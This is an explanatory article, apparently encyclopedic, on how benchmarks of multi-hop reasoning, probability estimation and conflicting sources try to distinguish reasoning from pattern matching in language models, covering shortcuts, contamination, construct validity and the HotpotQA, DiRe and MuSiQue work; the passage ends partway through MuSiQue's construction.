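# Multi-hop reasoning, uncertainty and conflicting evidence as tests of whether language models reason

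## The three kinds of test and the models that take them

Researchers use several kinds of question to test whether a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reason. Multi-hop questions require the model to combine facts in a series of inferences, or hops, each building on the last. Questions about uncertainty require it to estimate how probable something is from incomplete or unreliable evidence. In tests with conflicting sources, the model is given documents that contradict each other and has to decide which claims to accept.

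A model can reach a right answer by working it out or by matching the question to similar text from its training, and the answer alone doesn't show which it did. Researchers dispute what counts as reasoning, but the tests are all designed so that these two methods lead to different answers.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program trained to predict text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The capital of France is", the model passes the tokens, as numbers, through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The last layer produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, very probably "Paris", adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. Each run of the model is called a forward pass. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh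 and colleagues (2026) describe what people call reasoning in these models as this same operation, repeated.

The result of a forward pass depends on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal units affect each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on additional data, to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general. Some of this later training rewards the model for good outputs, and in mathematics and programming a computer can check whether an output deserves the reward.

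A language model can draw on facts stored in its weights during training and on facts that a user puts in the prompt, the text the model receives. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the standard terms for these, parametric knowledge and contextual knowledge. The two are hard to measure separately because nobody can simply look up where a sentence in the output came from. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) therefore uses a working definition that counts whatever follows from the prompt as contextual and everything else in the output as parametric. Under that definition, a conclusion that combines a supplied fact with a remembered one counts as parametric, even if the model used the supplied fact correctly.

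### Answering at once, in writing, or with tools

The same question can test different things depending on how the model has to answer it. If the model must answer at once, without writing down any steps, any inference has to happen inside its layers, which is called latent reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, identifies the number of layers as the main limit on latent reasoning, because each model has a fixed number of layers and a chain with too many steps can't be completed within them.

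Models get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. Each step becomes part of the input to later forward passes, so the text serves as memory. Users of earlier models prompted them to write these steps with an instruction like "think step by step". Developers now also train reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought without being told to.

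Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line, explaining that white sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. This defence could not have improved the answer, because it came afterwards. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on the coffee bean. Its chain of thought was also muddled, stating at one point that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well" for reasons that make little sense. A good answer can therefore follow a muddled chain. Whether the written steps report what happened inside the model is a separate question.

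Many current models can work with or without written steps, so researchers can give the same weights the same question both ways. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, list the controls: some models have an on/off switch for thinking, others have levels of effort, and others accept a maximum number of tokens. But *HyperThink* (2026) points out that a model with thinking turned off can still write a step-by-step solution in its answer, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the "off" setting of ordinary hybrid models as a softened form of thinking. Ning and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking off, still produced about 12,800 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers of at most three digits. Researchers testing latent reasoning therefore have to check what the model wrote or cap the length of its answer.

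An agent is a model with tools and software that lets it use them over many steps. It might search the web, run code, or keep notes. Tools change what a score means. If an agent looks up each fact in a chain separately, the test measures how well it searches as well as whether it can tell which fact it needs next. If it uses a computer to calculate a probability, the test no longer measures its arithmetic, only whether it set up the right calculation.

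### One item from each family

An item is a single question in a test, together with any material the model should use. Here is an invented two-hop item:

> Elsa Rourke designed the lighthouse at Tarn Point. Elsa Rourke grew up in Holmsea. The keeper of the lighthouse, Piet Dahl, grew up in Corrick. Where did the designer of the lighthouse grow up?

A correct solver first finds the designer, Rourke, and then the town where she grew up. Rourke is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops, and the question never names her. A pattern matcher might instead look for the sentence that most resembles the question. That sentence is about Dahl and contains both "lighthouse" and "grew up", so the pattern matcher would answer Corrick.

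Without the sentence about Dahl, the item no longer tests the inference, because a model can answer correctly by naming the only town mentioned. This is a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips an inference the item should require. Shortcuts can also use stored knowledge. Asked which country the author of *Frankenstein* came from, a model may retrieve Mary Shelley and then England, or it may reach the same answer by guessing that a famous novel in English had an English author.

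The family of tests about uncertainty needs some arithmetic:

> One lamp in ten from a factory is faulty. A machine rejects 80% of faulty lamps and 20% of good ones. If it rejects a lamp, what is the probability that the lamp is faulty?

Imagine 100 lamps. Ten are faulty, and the machine rejects 8 of them. Ninety are good, and the machine rejects 18 of those. So 26 lamps end up in the reject bin and 8 of them are faulty, which makes the probability 8/26, or about 31%. This number is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence has come in. Bayes' rule gives the same result without the imaginary lamps:

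P(faulty | rejected) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

A correct solver has to combine how common faults are with how reliable the machine is. One shortcut is to copy the 80% from the question. A subtler one is to reply with a low number whenever a question has this format. A model could learn this from textbooks, which are full of such puzzles, usually about a rare disease and a medical test, with answers that are usually surprisingly low.

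The choice of numbers determines whether the item can detect the first of these shortcuts. If half the lamps are faulty, the machine now rejects 40 faulty lamps and 10 good ones out of every 100, so the right answer is 40/50, or exactly 80%. A model that copies the 80% from the question gets the same mark as one that calculates it.

The last item contains a contradiction:

> The museum's website, updated this week, reads, "We are closed on Tuesdays." A guidebook printed four years ago reads, "The museum is open every day, including Tuesdays." Is the museum open this Tuesday?

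Both statements may have been true when written, but they cannot both be true of this Tuesday. A correct solver identifies the conflict and answers no, because the website is newer and a museum is in a good position to know its own hours. Ideally it also mentions that the guidebook disagrees. A pattern matcher might follow whichever passage it read last, or the one worded most like the question, a preference that Augenstein's group has observed in real models. Here both habits favour the guidebook. A tester can expose the first habit by reversing the order of the two reports, which should not affect the answer. If the tester instead changed the dates, so that the website had not been updated for four years and the guidebook was new, the right answer would be much less clear, and a good answer would include that uncertainty.

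Augenstein calls facts that change over time, such as opening hours, temporal facts. Static facts do not change. Disputable facts depend on the viewpoint, so a test item about one may have no single right answer to score against. Two documents can contradict each other, but a single document can also contradict the model's stored knowledge, and that knowledge can contradict itself if the training text did.

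### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, treating each as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the word problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that are correct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The reviewers consider GSM8K a good measure of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

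Gaps in knowledge often make failures hard to interpret. A model that fails the *Frankenstein* question may be unable to chain facts, or it may not know who wrote the book. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the required knowledge separately and taking the result into account. Questions about made-up people and towns, such as the lighthouse item, avoid the problem because the prompt contains every fact needed.

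Each item comes with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers count as correct. Many items also contain distractors, material that could mislead a solver. These are the wrong options in a multiple-choice item or, in an item with documents, passages that look relevant but do not help, like the one about Piet Dahl.

The score is usually the percentage of items answered correctly. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. The score therefore depends on how well the software extracts the answers. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that one run on a benchmark of questions about videos scored 17.3% with the benchmark's own scoring program and 50.8% with a different program for extracting the answers. Small differences between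 models may also be unreliable, since only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The chance level is the score that random guessing would earn. It is 25% with four options, 10% with ten, and usually close to zero when the model must write its own answer. Chance is a low bar because a model can often beat it without doing what the test requires. A shortcut baseline measures how far above chance a model can get this way. Researchers withhold something the model should need, such as the question, a document or a picture, and score its answers.

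*BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with four options: a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. Even without the question, a model can pick the soda can because it is the only drink. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model that saw only the options scored 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%. On MMMU Pro, which asks about images and has ten options per item, the score was 51% without the image or the question. Sometimes the model also needs the question. In the study of video benchmarks, models that never saw the videos beat chance on all six by 6.2 to 27.6 percentage points, but they fell back to roughly chance when the question was missing too.

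A high shortcut baseline does not prove that the model used a superficial trick. In the soda can example, a model might reason that the other three things do not degrade, infer that the missing question was about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) makes this point about reasoning models and recommends reading their chains of thought to distinguish such inferences from superficial tricks. The inference is fairly clever, but the item still fails to test what it was meant to test.

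Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), it usually happens when the training data includes the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems, or fine-tuning sets with similar questions. Some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. Paraphrases and translations also count, so a search for exact copies misses some contamination, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method detects every type. Prevention is more promising than detection. Benchmark makers can keep some items secret or use a program to generate new ones. The lamp item suits the second approach because anyone can change the percentages and recompute the answer. Inventing names protects an item only until someone publishes it.

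### Cases unlike the training data

Even a clean benchmark contains only a small sample of the possible questions, and that sample may be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues mention competition problems written for students without calculators. These problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle more awkward numbers.

The difference between reasoning and pattern matching matters in practice because people ask language models questions that no benchmark contains. A model that reasons should cope with an unfamiliar case if it has the facts and makes no mistakes, while one that matches patterns depends on the case resembling earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues refer to breakdowns on inputs unlike those in training as out-of-distribution failures. They also describe a wider "evaluation gap" between how well systems perform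 in tests and in real use.

Such a failure can arrive without warning. Suppose half the lamp factory's lamps are faulty. A model that copies the machine's 80% is then exactly right, and its users come to trust it. Later the factory repairs its production line, and the share of faulty lamps drops to one in a hundred. The probability that a rejected lamp is faulty is now about 4%, but the model still answers 80% in the same confident prose.

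## What separates reasoning from pattern matching

A model that gives 80% as its answer to every version of the lamp question is matching a pattern, and hardly anyone would call that reasoning. Most cases are less clear, partly because researchers use both terms to mean several things. A test can rule out one kind of pattern matching without ruling out the others, and a model can reason in one sense but not in another.

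### Four kinds of pattern matching

The simplest kind of pattern matching is recalling a stored answer, which a model can do when contamination has put the test question and its answer in the training data. People do this too. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives the example of an old interview question, why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but once it appeared in collections of interview questions, a good answer mostly showed that the candidate had studied one of them.

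A surface cue is a feature of the question that tends to go with the right answer but doesn't determine it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist using little more than cues. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote it, ranked a set of keywords, with "father" above "everybody". If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program ignored the fear and returned one of its stock replies about fathers.

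Filling in a known template, a learned procedure with gaps for the names or numbers in the question, takes more. In remarks published as *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, the AI researcher François Chollet gives the example of equations such as 3x + 5 = 2. Someone who has learned the routine can solve any equation of this form, but Chollet counts that as higher-order memorisation. He reserves "reasoning" for constructing a procedure new to the solver, such as working out how to solve ax + b = c from the four operations of arithmetic. He held that language models could not do this on their own.

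The last kind is generalising from similar cases, with no explicit template. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the psychologists Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) describe it as a response to the whole situation, including details that should be irrelevant. For example, if Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting that is north of Ali. Yet people got 64% of such questions right for distant things like cities and 58% for nearby things like paintings. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting makes people think of a room, where few people think in compass directions.

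These habits fail on different items. Recall is useless on any new question. A cue misleads once it no longer predicts the answer, as happened when the tester changed the share of faulty lamps. A template fails when the structure of the problem changes. Generalisation from similar cases gets worse gradually as the content becomes less familiar, so it is the hardest of the four to detect.

### Three meanings of "reasoning"

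In one sense, a system reasons about a type of problem if it answers correctly whatever names, numbers or objects appear in it. For example, someone who understands that a person facing north will face south after a half turn should also know that a person facing south will face north. Testers can check this behaviour directly, though only on a sample of the variants.

In another sense, which concerns process, a system reasons if it computes intermediate results and those results cause its answer. In the lighthouse item, the model has to identify the designer, Rourke. If an experimenter could replace Rourke with Dahl, the keeper, inside the model, the answer should change from Holmsea to Corrick. Writing down "Rourke" isn't enough, since a written step may have no effect on what follows.

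In the remaining sense, reasoning means conforming to a norm, such as the rules of logic or Bayes' rule. By this standard, 31% is the right answer to the original lamp question, however the solver reached it.

The three often don't occur together. A student who sets up Bayes' rule correctly but makes a mistake in the division has intermediate results that cause the answer, but the answer is wrong. A printed table of correct posteriors conforms to the norm and covers as many variants as it has rows, but it computes nothing. Disputes about whether models "really" reason are often between someone judging the process and someone judging the scores.

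*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that the definitions of reasoning in key papers on language processing don't fit the way language models are trained and produce text. Højer treats a model as a finite-order Markov kernel, a rule that turns a limited stretch of text into probabilities for the next token. On this view, outputs that look like reasoning reflect statistical regularities, and nothing guarantees that they are logically consistent. This is a serious point about whether the outputs meet the standards of logic, but it settles less about how a model produces them. A program that read the lamp question, applied Bayes' rule and printed the result token by token would also fit the description. The dispute is about how a model gets from the text to the probabilities, and the word "kernel" covers any method of doing that.

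### A machine that only looks things up

Block invented the standard example of perfect behaviour without reasoning. In it, a large team of programmers writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which at least one of them responds sensibly throughout. The programmers might model the responses on one person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. They load the list into a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on for the hour.

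The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, and that no list of correct responses, however long, can logically guarantee the right process.

An obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block himself supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but the objection is a good one when testing a language model, which is a physical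 object with limited storage.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates that an unrestricted conversation of less than a minute would expose a machine that had only memorised its replies. He assumes that the universe can store no more than 10^200 bits, a deliberately generous figure. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each character. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more texts than the universe could store. A later summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reduces the time to a few seconds.

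The same calculation works for questions that chain facts. Suppose a model knows a million entities, and each has 100 relations, such as birthplace or employer, that lead to exactly one other entity. The number of questions grows a hundredfold with each hop:

- one hop: 10^6 × 100 = 10^8 questions
- two hops: 10^6 × 100^2 = 10^10 questions
- three hops: 10^6 × 100^3 = 10^12 questions

It takes about 20 bits to pick out one entity from a million, so the single facts fit into 250 megabytes, while a table of answers to all the three-hop questions needs 2.5 terabytes. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, so the table would not fit even if the model stored nothing else. A fourth hop would raise the requirement to 250 terabytes. A model that reliably answers questions from across this whole range must be combining facts somehow.

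Combining facts also involves looking them up, but retrieving single facts from memory is compatible with reasoning about a chain of them. An example in Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) shows why. He imagines a person who can't add and who is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. A book with the sum of every possible list would need 10^200 entries. A pamphlet could do the same job with a table of sums for single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. According to Levesque, a person who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even though they look up every pair of digits. The pamphlet's method counts as adding because it extends easily to longer lists, which the book could never do.

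The argument from storage has limits. A model doesn't need the answers to a trillion questions if the benchmark contains a thousand and they are all on the web. It can also use regularities that take little space to store. English is the answer to many questions that end by asking for someone's native language, so a model that guesses English will often be right without storing anything about the person. The number of possible questions rules out memorizing every answer, but it is much weaker evidence against cues and templates, since each one can cover many questions.

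### The argument from success

Tests of reasoning rely on an argument that their makers seldom spell out:

1. A system can score above a known baseline on these items only by inference.
2. The model scores above that baseline.
3. Therefore the model infers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it shows only that the model sometimes makes the inference, not that it has a general ability to make it. If random guessing scores 25%, for example, a model could score 40% by solving a fifth of the items and guessing on the rest.

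To test a general ability, the sample of items has to represent all the items the tester could have asked. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If many darts are thrown and most hit red, the patch is probably large. He calculates that if a system can answer no more than half of all possible items, its chance of getting over 75% of k random items right is at most e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 items and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

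These odds assume random draws, and benchmark makers seldom draw at random. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of items from easily available datasets. If those datasets were also easily available to whoever assembled the training data, their items are probably more likely than randomly drawn ones to have appeared in training. A contaminated item also undermines the baseline, since a model that has memorised the answer doesn't need to infer anything.

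The first premise is harder to defend because it covers every possible way of answering, including shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Testers can measure baselines only for the shortcuts they know, and there is some reason to worry about the others. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), people in the 1990s found it hard to imagine that brute-force search could beat the world chess champion, and then it did. The article also describes work by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, which found reasoning models using surface-level shortcuts on visual puzzles carefully designed to test abstract reasoning.

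Nobody can prove that no such shortcut exists, so the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, which is how the philosopher James Moor defended conversational tests of machine intelligence. Shieber points out that the best available explanation can still be wrong. He also doubts that anyone can judge whether "the machine is intelligent" is a better explanation than "the machine is looking up the replies" without assuming the answer.

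The second doubt seems too pessimistic when the rival explanations are specific. If testers suspect that a model relies on a cue, they can write items in which the cue and the inference lead to different answers. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, recommends problems whose solution the tester has planted, and familiar problems with an unusual extra condition, so that looking up the published solution doesn't help. To keep working through many such changes, a shortcut has to become increasingly elaborate. Eventually it works on every variant, and then it is like Levesque's example of a roundabout method that still counts as addition because it gives the right sum for any list of numbers.

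Abram also points out that if a problem has a published solution, the model may retrieve it, and if there is none, the tester may be unable to mark the answer. Mathematical problems can avoid this dilemma because experts can check a proof that they couldn't have found. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. No training data contained the answer. This is about as strong as evidence against simple recall can get, and it's hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that language models can't put together new procedures on their own. It doesn't show how the same model handles everyday questions, where stored answers and cues are plentiful.

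### The argument from failure

Critics of language models often make the reverse argument. They say the model can't infer because it gets these items wrong, and a system that can infer would get them right.

The linguistic distinction between competence and performance complicates the first step. Competence is what a system's mechanisms are capable of, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Block cites Noam Chomsky's view that the human mechanisms for understanding language can handle sentences of any length, although boredom, distraction and limited memory stop people well before that. A person who loses track of a 200-word sentence still knows the grammar. A language model's performance may likewise suffer because it lacks a fact, as with the *Frankenstein* question, or because of the format in which it has to answer. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks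 require a specific output format, which can be difficult for models.

People also fail items of this kind, and not only through carelessness. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories about everyday events and had them choose between two words to complete each one. The people averaged 71%. Another 70 people were retested on questions they had got wrong, and an error the first time made another error 3.84 times as likely. The models tended to do badly on the same kinds of question as people. For gemma-4-12b, the model that most resembled people, accuracy across question types correlated with human accuracy at 0.89.

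In one story, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly said colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% gave that answer. Studdiford and Lupyan treat this as an effect of irrelevant content, but the answer key may be wrong if 99% of people "fail" an item, since a reader can reasonably assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. Other errors are harder to excuse, such as people's systematic mistakes about whether a wagon moves when Ali pushes on it while sitting inside.

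The researchers then looked for the source of the resemblance in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether the story mentioned a painting or a mountain, while others responded to the abstract relation, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads made gemma-4-12b's answers much less like people's, but switching off the abstract heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

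Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday situations, and that anyone who takes the resulting errors as proof that models don't reason must say the same of people. The comparison undermines that argument, but it doesn't establish that people and models work alike internally, because the researchers could intervene only on the models. It also provides little evidence about the strongest systems. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, and their answers resembled people's less.

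One can always blame a model's failure on something that interfered with its competence, so that explanation needs to be tested. If missing knowledge caused the errors, supplying the facts should remove them. If the format caused them, a simpler format should help. When the score stays low after the tester has removed every interference that the model's defenders have named, inability becomes the better explanation.

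### Can anyone tell from outside?

In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Kambhampati says that it is in general impossible to tell whether a system solved a reasoning problem by reasoning or from memory. He compares the tester to a fitness trainer who asks a client over the phone for ten crunches, hears straining noises and then "done", and can't know whether the client did them. A reasoning model's written steps may likewise be no evidence that it reasoned. His own group found that replacing correct steps with irrelevant ones did not hurt performance on a formal task.

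Kambhampati's working hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine reports it, is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval". On this view, the steps a model writes become part of its input and make a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling related words can jog a person's memory. The model then combines pieces that resemble solutions in its training data. Kambhampati places this somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

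The strongest reply is that testers have more options than the trainer on the telephone. They choose the questions, and they can draw them at random from a set too large for any model to store. Shieber's and Levesque's calculations show that this is enough to rule out recall of whole answers without looking inside the machine. When a developer has published a model's weights, researchers can also change an intermediate result inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders can't do this with the leading commercial models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought either.

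Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI has a different objection. He thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do, and he attributes some well-known failures to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have. Mitchell answers that people can trust a system only if it gets the right answer for the right reason, particularly in fields where they can't check the result. Unlike a proof, a medical judgement based on conflicting reports usually can't be checked on its own merits.

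Kambhampati's claim is convincing for a single answer, or for a benchmark whose overlap with the training data is unknown, but it goes too far as a claim of general impossibility. It is strongest at the border between reasoning and filling in a very flexible template, where the difficulty may be more in defining the terms than in designing the tests. His hypothesis does make one falsifiable prediction, which is that models have an "inference horizon", a limit set by their training on how many steps they can follow. He accepts that newer models can follow more steps. If accuracy stopped depending on how far a problem goes beyond the training examples, "approximate retrieval" would no longer explain much.

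### Construct validity

Both arguments use a test score to draw a conclusion about an ability, so both depend on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures that ability. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which they couldn't observe directly. Bean and colleagues divide it into several types. A test has content validity if its items cover all the important aspects of the ability. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't also agree with those of tests of something else. A multi-hop benchmark would lack discriminant validity if its scores rose and fell with knowledge of single facts. Predictive validity is how well the scores predict later performance.

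Many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure, or evidence that they measure it. Reasoning was among the most common subjects in Bean and colleagues' review, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across all subjects, 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 32.4% compared the models with people. Where researchers can't agree on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning.

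GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its makers described it as a probe of informal reasoning whose difficulty came from reading comprehension as well as logic. The problems also require arithmetic, and a wrong answer could reflect any of the three, so the reviewers recommend measuring how much each contributes. They also cite a later study in which scores dropped significantly on new questions of the same type, probably because the original questions had appeared in the models' training data.

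Comparing several benchmarks can help, since a flaw in one is unlikely to affect them all, but model size complicates the comparison. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows this with latent factor models, which psychologists use to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why scores on many tests go together. When Kearns applied this method to results from a public leaderboard, one factor dominated, and it appeared to stand mainly for model size. Because larger models do better at almost everything, Kearns built size into the statistical model as an influence on abilities, which in turn influence scores. This version fitted the data better than the psychologists' method and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method computer scientists had developed to forecast performance.

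A correlation between two reasoning tests is weak evidence that they measure the same ability. If large models beat small ones at both chaining facts and estimating probabilities, the scores will correlate even if the two skills have nothing else in common. Comparing models of similar size is a better test, because the correlation should shrink unless something other than size connects the skills.

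## Questions that need several documents, and how to stop a model skipping a step

A multi-hop question is a composition of lookups. If f1 and f2 each take one item and return another, the answer to a two-hop question about x is

answer = f2(f1(x))

In "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", x is the band, f1 returns Thom Yorke, and f2 returns Yorke's date of birth. The question is a chain because you have to identify Yorke, the bridge entity, before you can look up his date of birth.

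Some questions need two documents, but neither lookup depends on the other. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" is a comparison. It names both players, so a solver can look them up in either order and compare the numbers. "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" is an intersection, because the answer must be both a former Pirate and someone with that nickname. A model that is poor at chains can still score well on a benchmark that mixes them with these other types.

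### HotpotQA and its shortcuts

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses all three questions as examples. Earlier multi-hop benchmarks had relied on databases of facts, which limited the variety of questions. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's 112,779 questions after reading the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, usually linked, and each question had to need both. In the standard version, a model receives the two relevant paragraphs and eight distractors that share words with the question. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of the test and validation questions by hand and classed 42% as chains, 27% as comparisons and 15% as intersections. They judged that only 6% could be answered from a single paragraph.

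Scores on HotpotQA are usually F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "Barack Obama" and the model writes "President Barack Obama", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale of 100.

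In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and kept the one from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain an answer. It scored 67, while the best models that could combine paragraphs scored just under 70.

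One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The model is supposed to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, then that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can ignore the reserve and take the name from that paragraph. People can skip a step too. Graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when the researchers withheld one of the two relevant ones.

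Min and colleagues then examined 100 questions with a bridge entity and found that only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question. Another 26 contained redundant detail. For example, one question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him. Eight were plainly single-hop, and four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. The share answerable in one hop is far above the 6% that Yang and colleagues estimated, probably because a question can seem to need two paragraphs until you consider what else is in the prompt.

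Distractors chosen to fool a particular model may stop working as a remedy once a model has trained on similar ones. When Min and colleagues added paragraphs likely to mislead their own model, its score fell from 67 to 47. After they retrained it with distractors of this kind, its score recovered to 60, although the model still didn't combine information from different paragraphs.

### Finding each fact without linking them

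The single-paragraph model showed that shortcuts could earn a high score on HotpotQA, but not that ordinary models, which read all ten paragraphs together, were taking them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, developed a way to estimate how much ordinary models relied on shortcuts.

They define disconnected reasoning as finding each supporting fact without using one to find the other. Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model that reasons properly finds the year, 1947, and looks for a country that became independent then. A model that uses disconnected reasoning looks for anything about the start of the Cold War and, separately, for any country whose date of independence is given. If India is the only such country in the prompt, both models give the right answer and identify the right two facts.

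To tell combining facts apart from using shortcuts, the researchers ran a model on each question twice, removing a different supporting fact each time, and kept whichever answer the model was more confident in. Neither run contained both facts, so the model could not have reached a right answer by linking them in the text. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but by this estimate only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts. A much simpler older model gained roughly as many points that way, so most of the apparent progress between the two came from better shortcuts.

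The 17.5 points may be an underestimate, because a model that can find India without the date might still use the date when it's given, and the probe would count that question as disconnected. The researchers did confirm that a version of XLNet restricted to one paragraph at a time scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, as it should.

They also proposed a remedy, which gives each question several versions of its documents, some of them missing a supporting fact. The model earns credit only if it identifies which versions are insufficient and answers the question from the complete one. A model that uses disconnected reasoning doesn't detect the missing fact, because it never used that fact. With this change, the score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

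### Building MuSiQue

The same group then built *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark designed from the start to prevent disconnected reasoning. They suppose that a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, so it completes a chain of k hops with probability p^k. They also suppose that it can guess the last answer without the earlier ones, with probability r. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.7, working through every hop succeeds 81% of the time on two hops and 73% on three, which beats guessing. On four hops it succeeds only 66% of the time, so guessing works better. A benchmark should therefore make r smaller than p^k.

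Instead of asking people to invent multi-hop questions, the group assembled them from existing single-hop ones. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three parts:

1. At what location did Billy Giles die? Belfast.
2. What part of the UK is Belfast located in? Northern Ireland.
3. What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland? Pound sterling.

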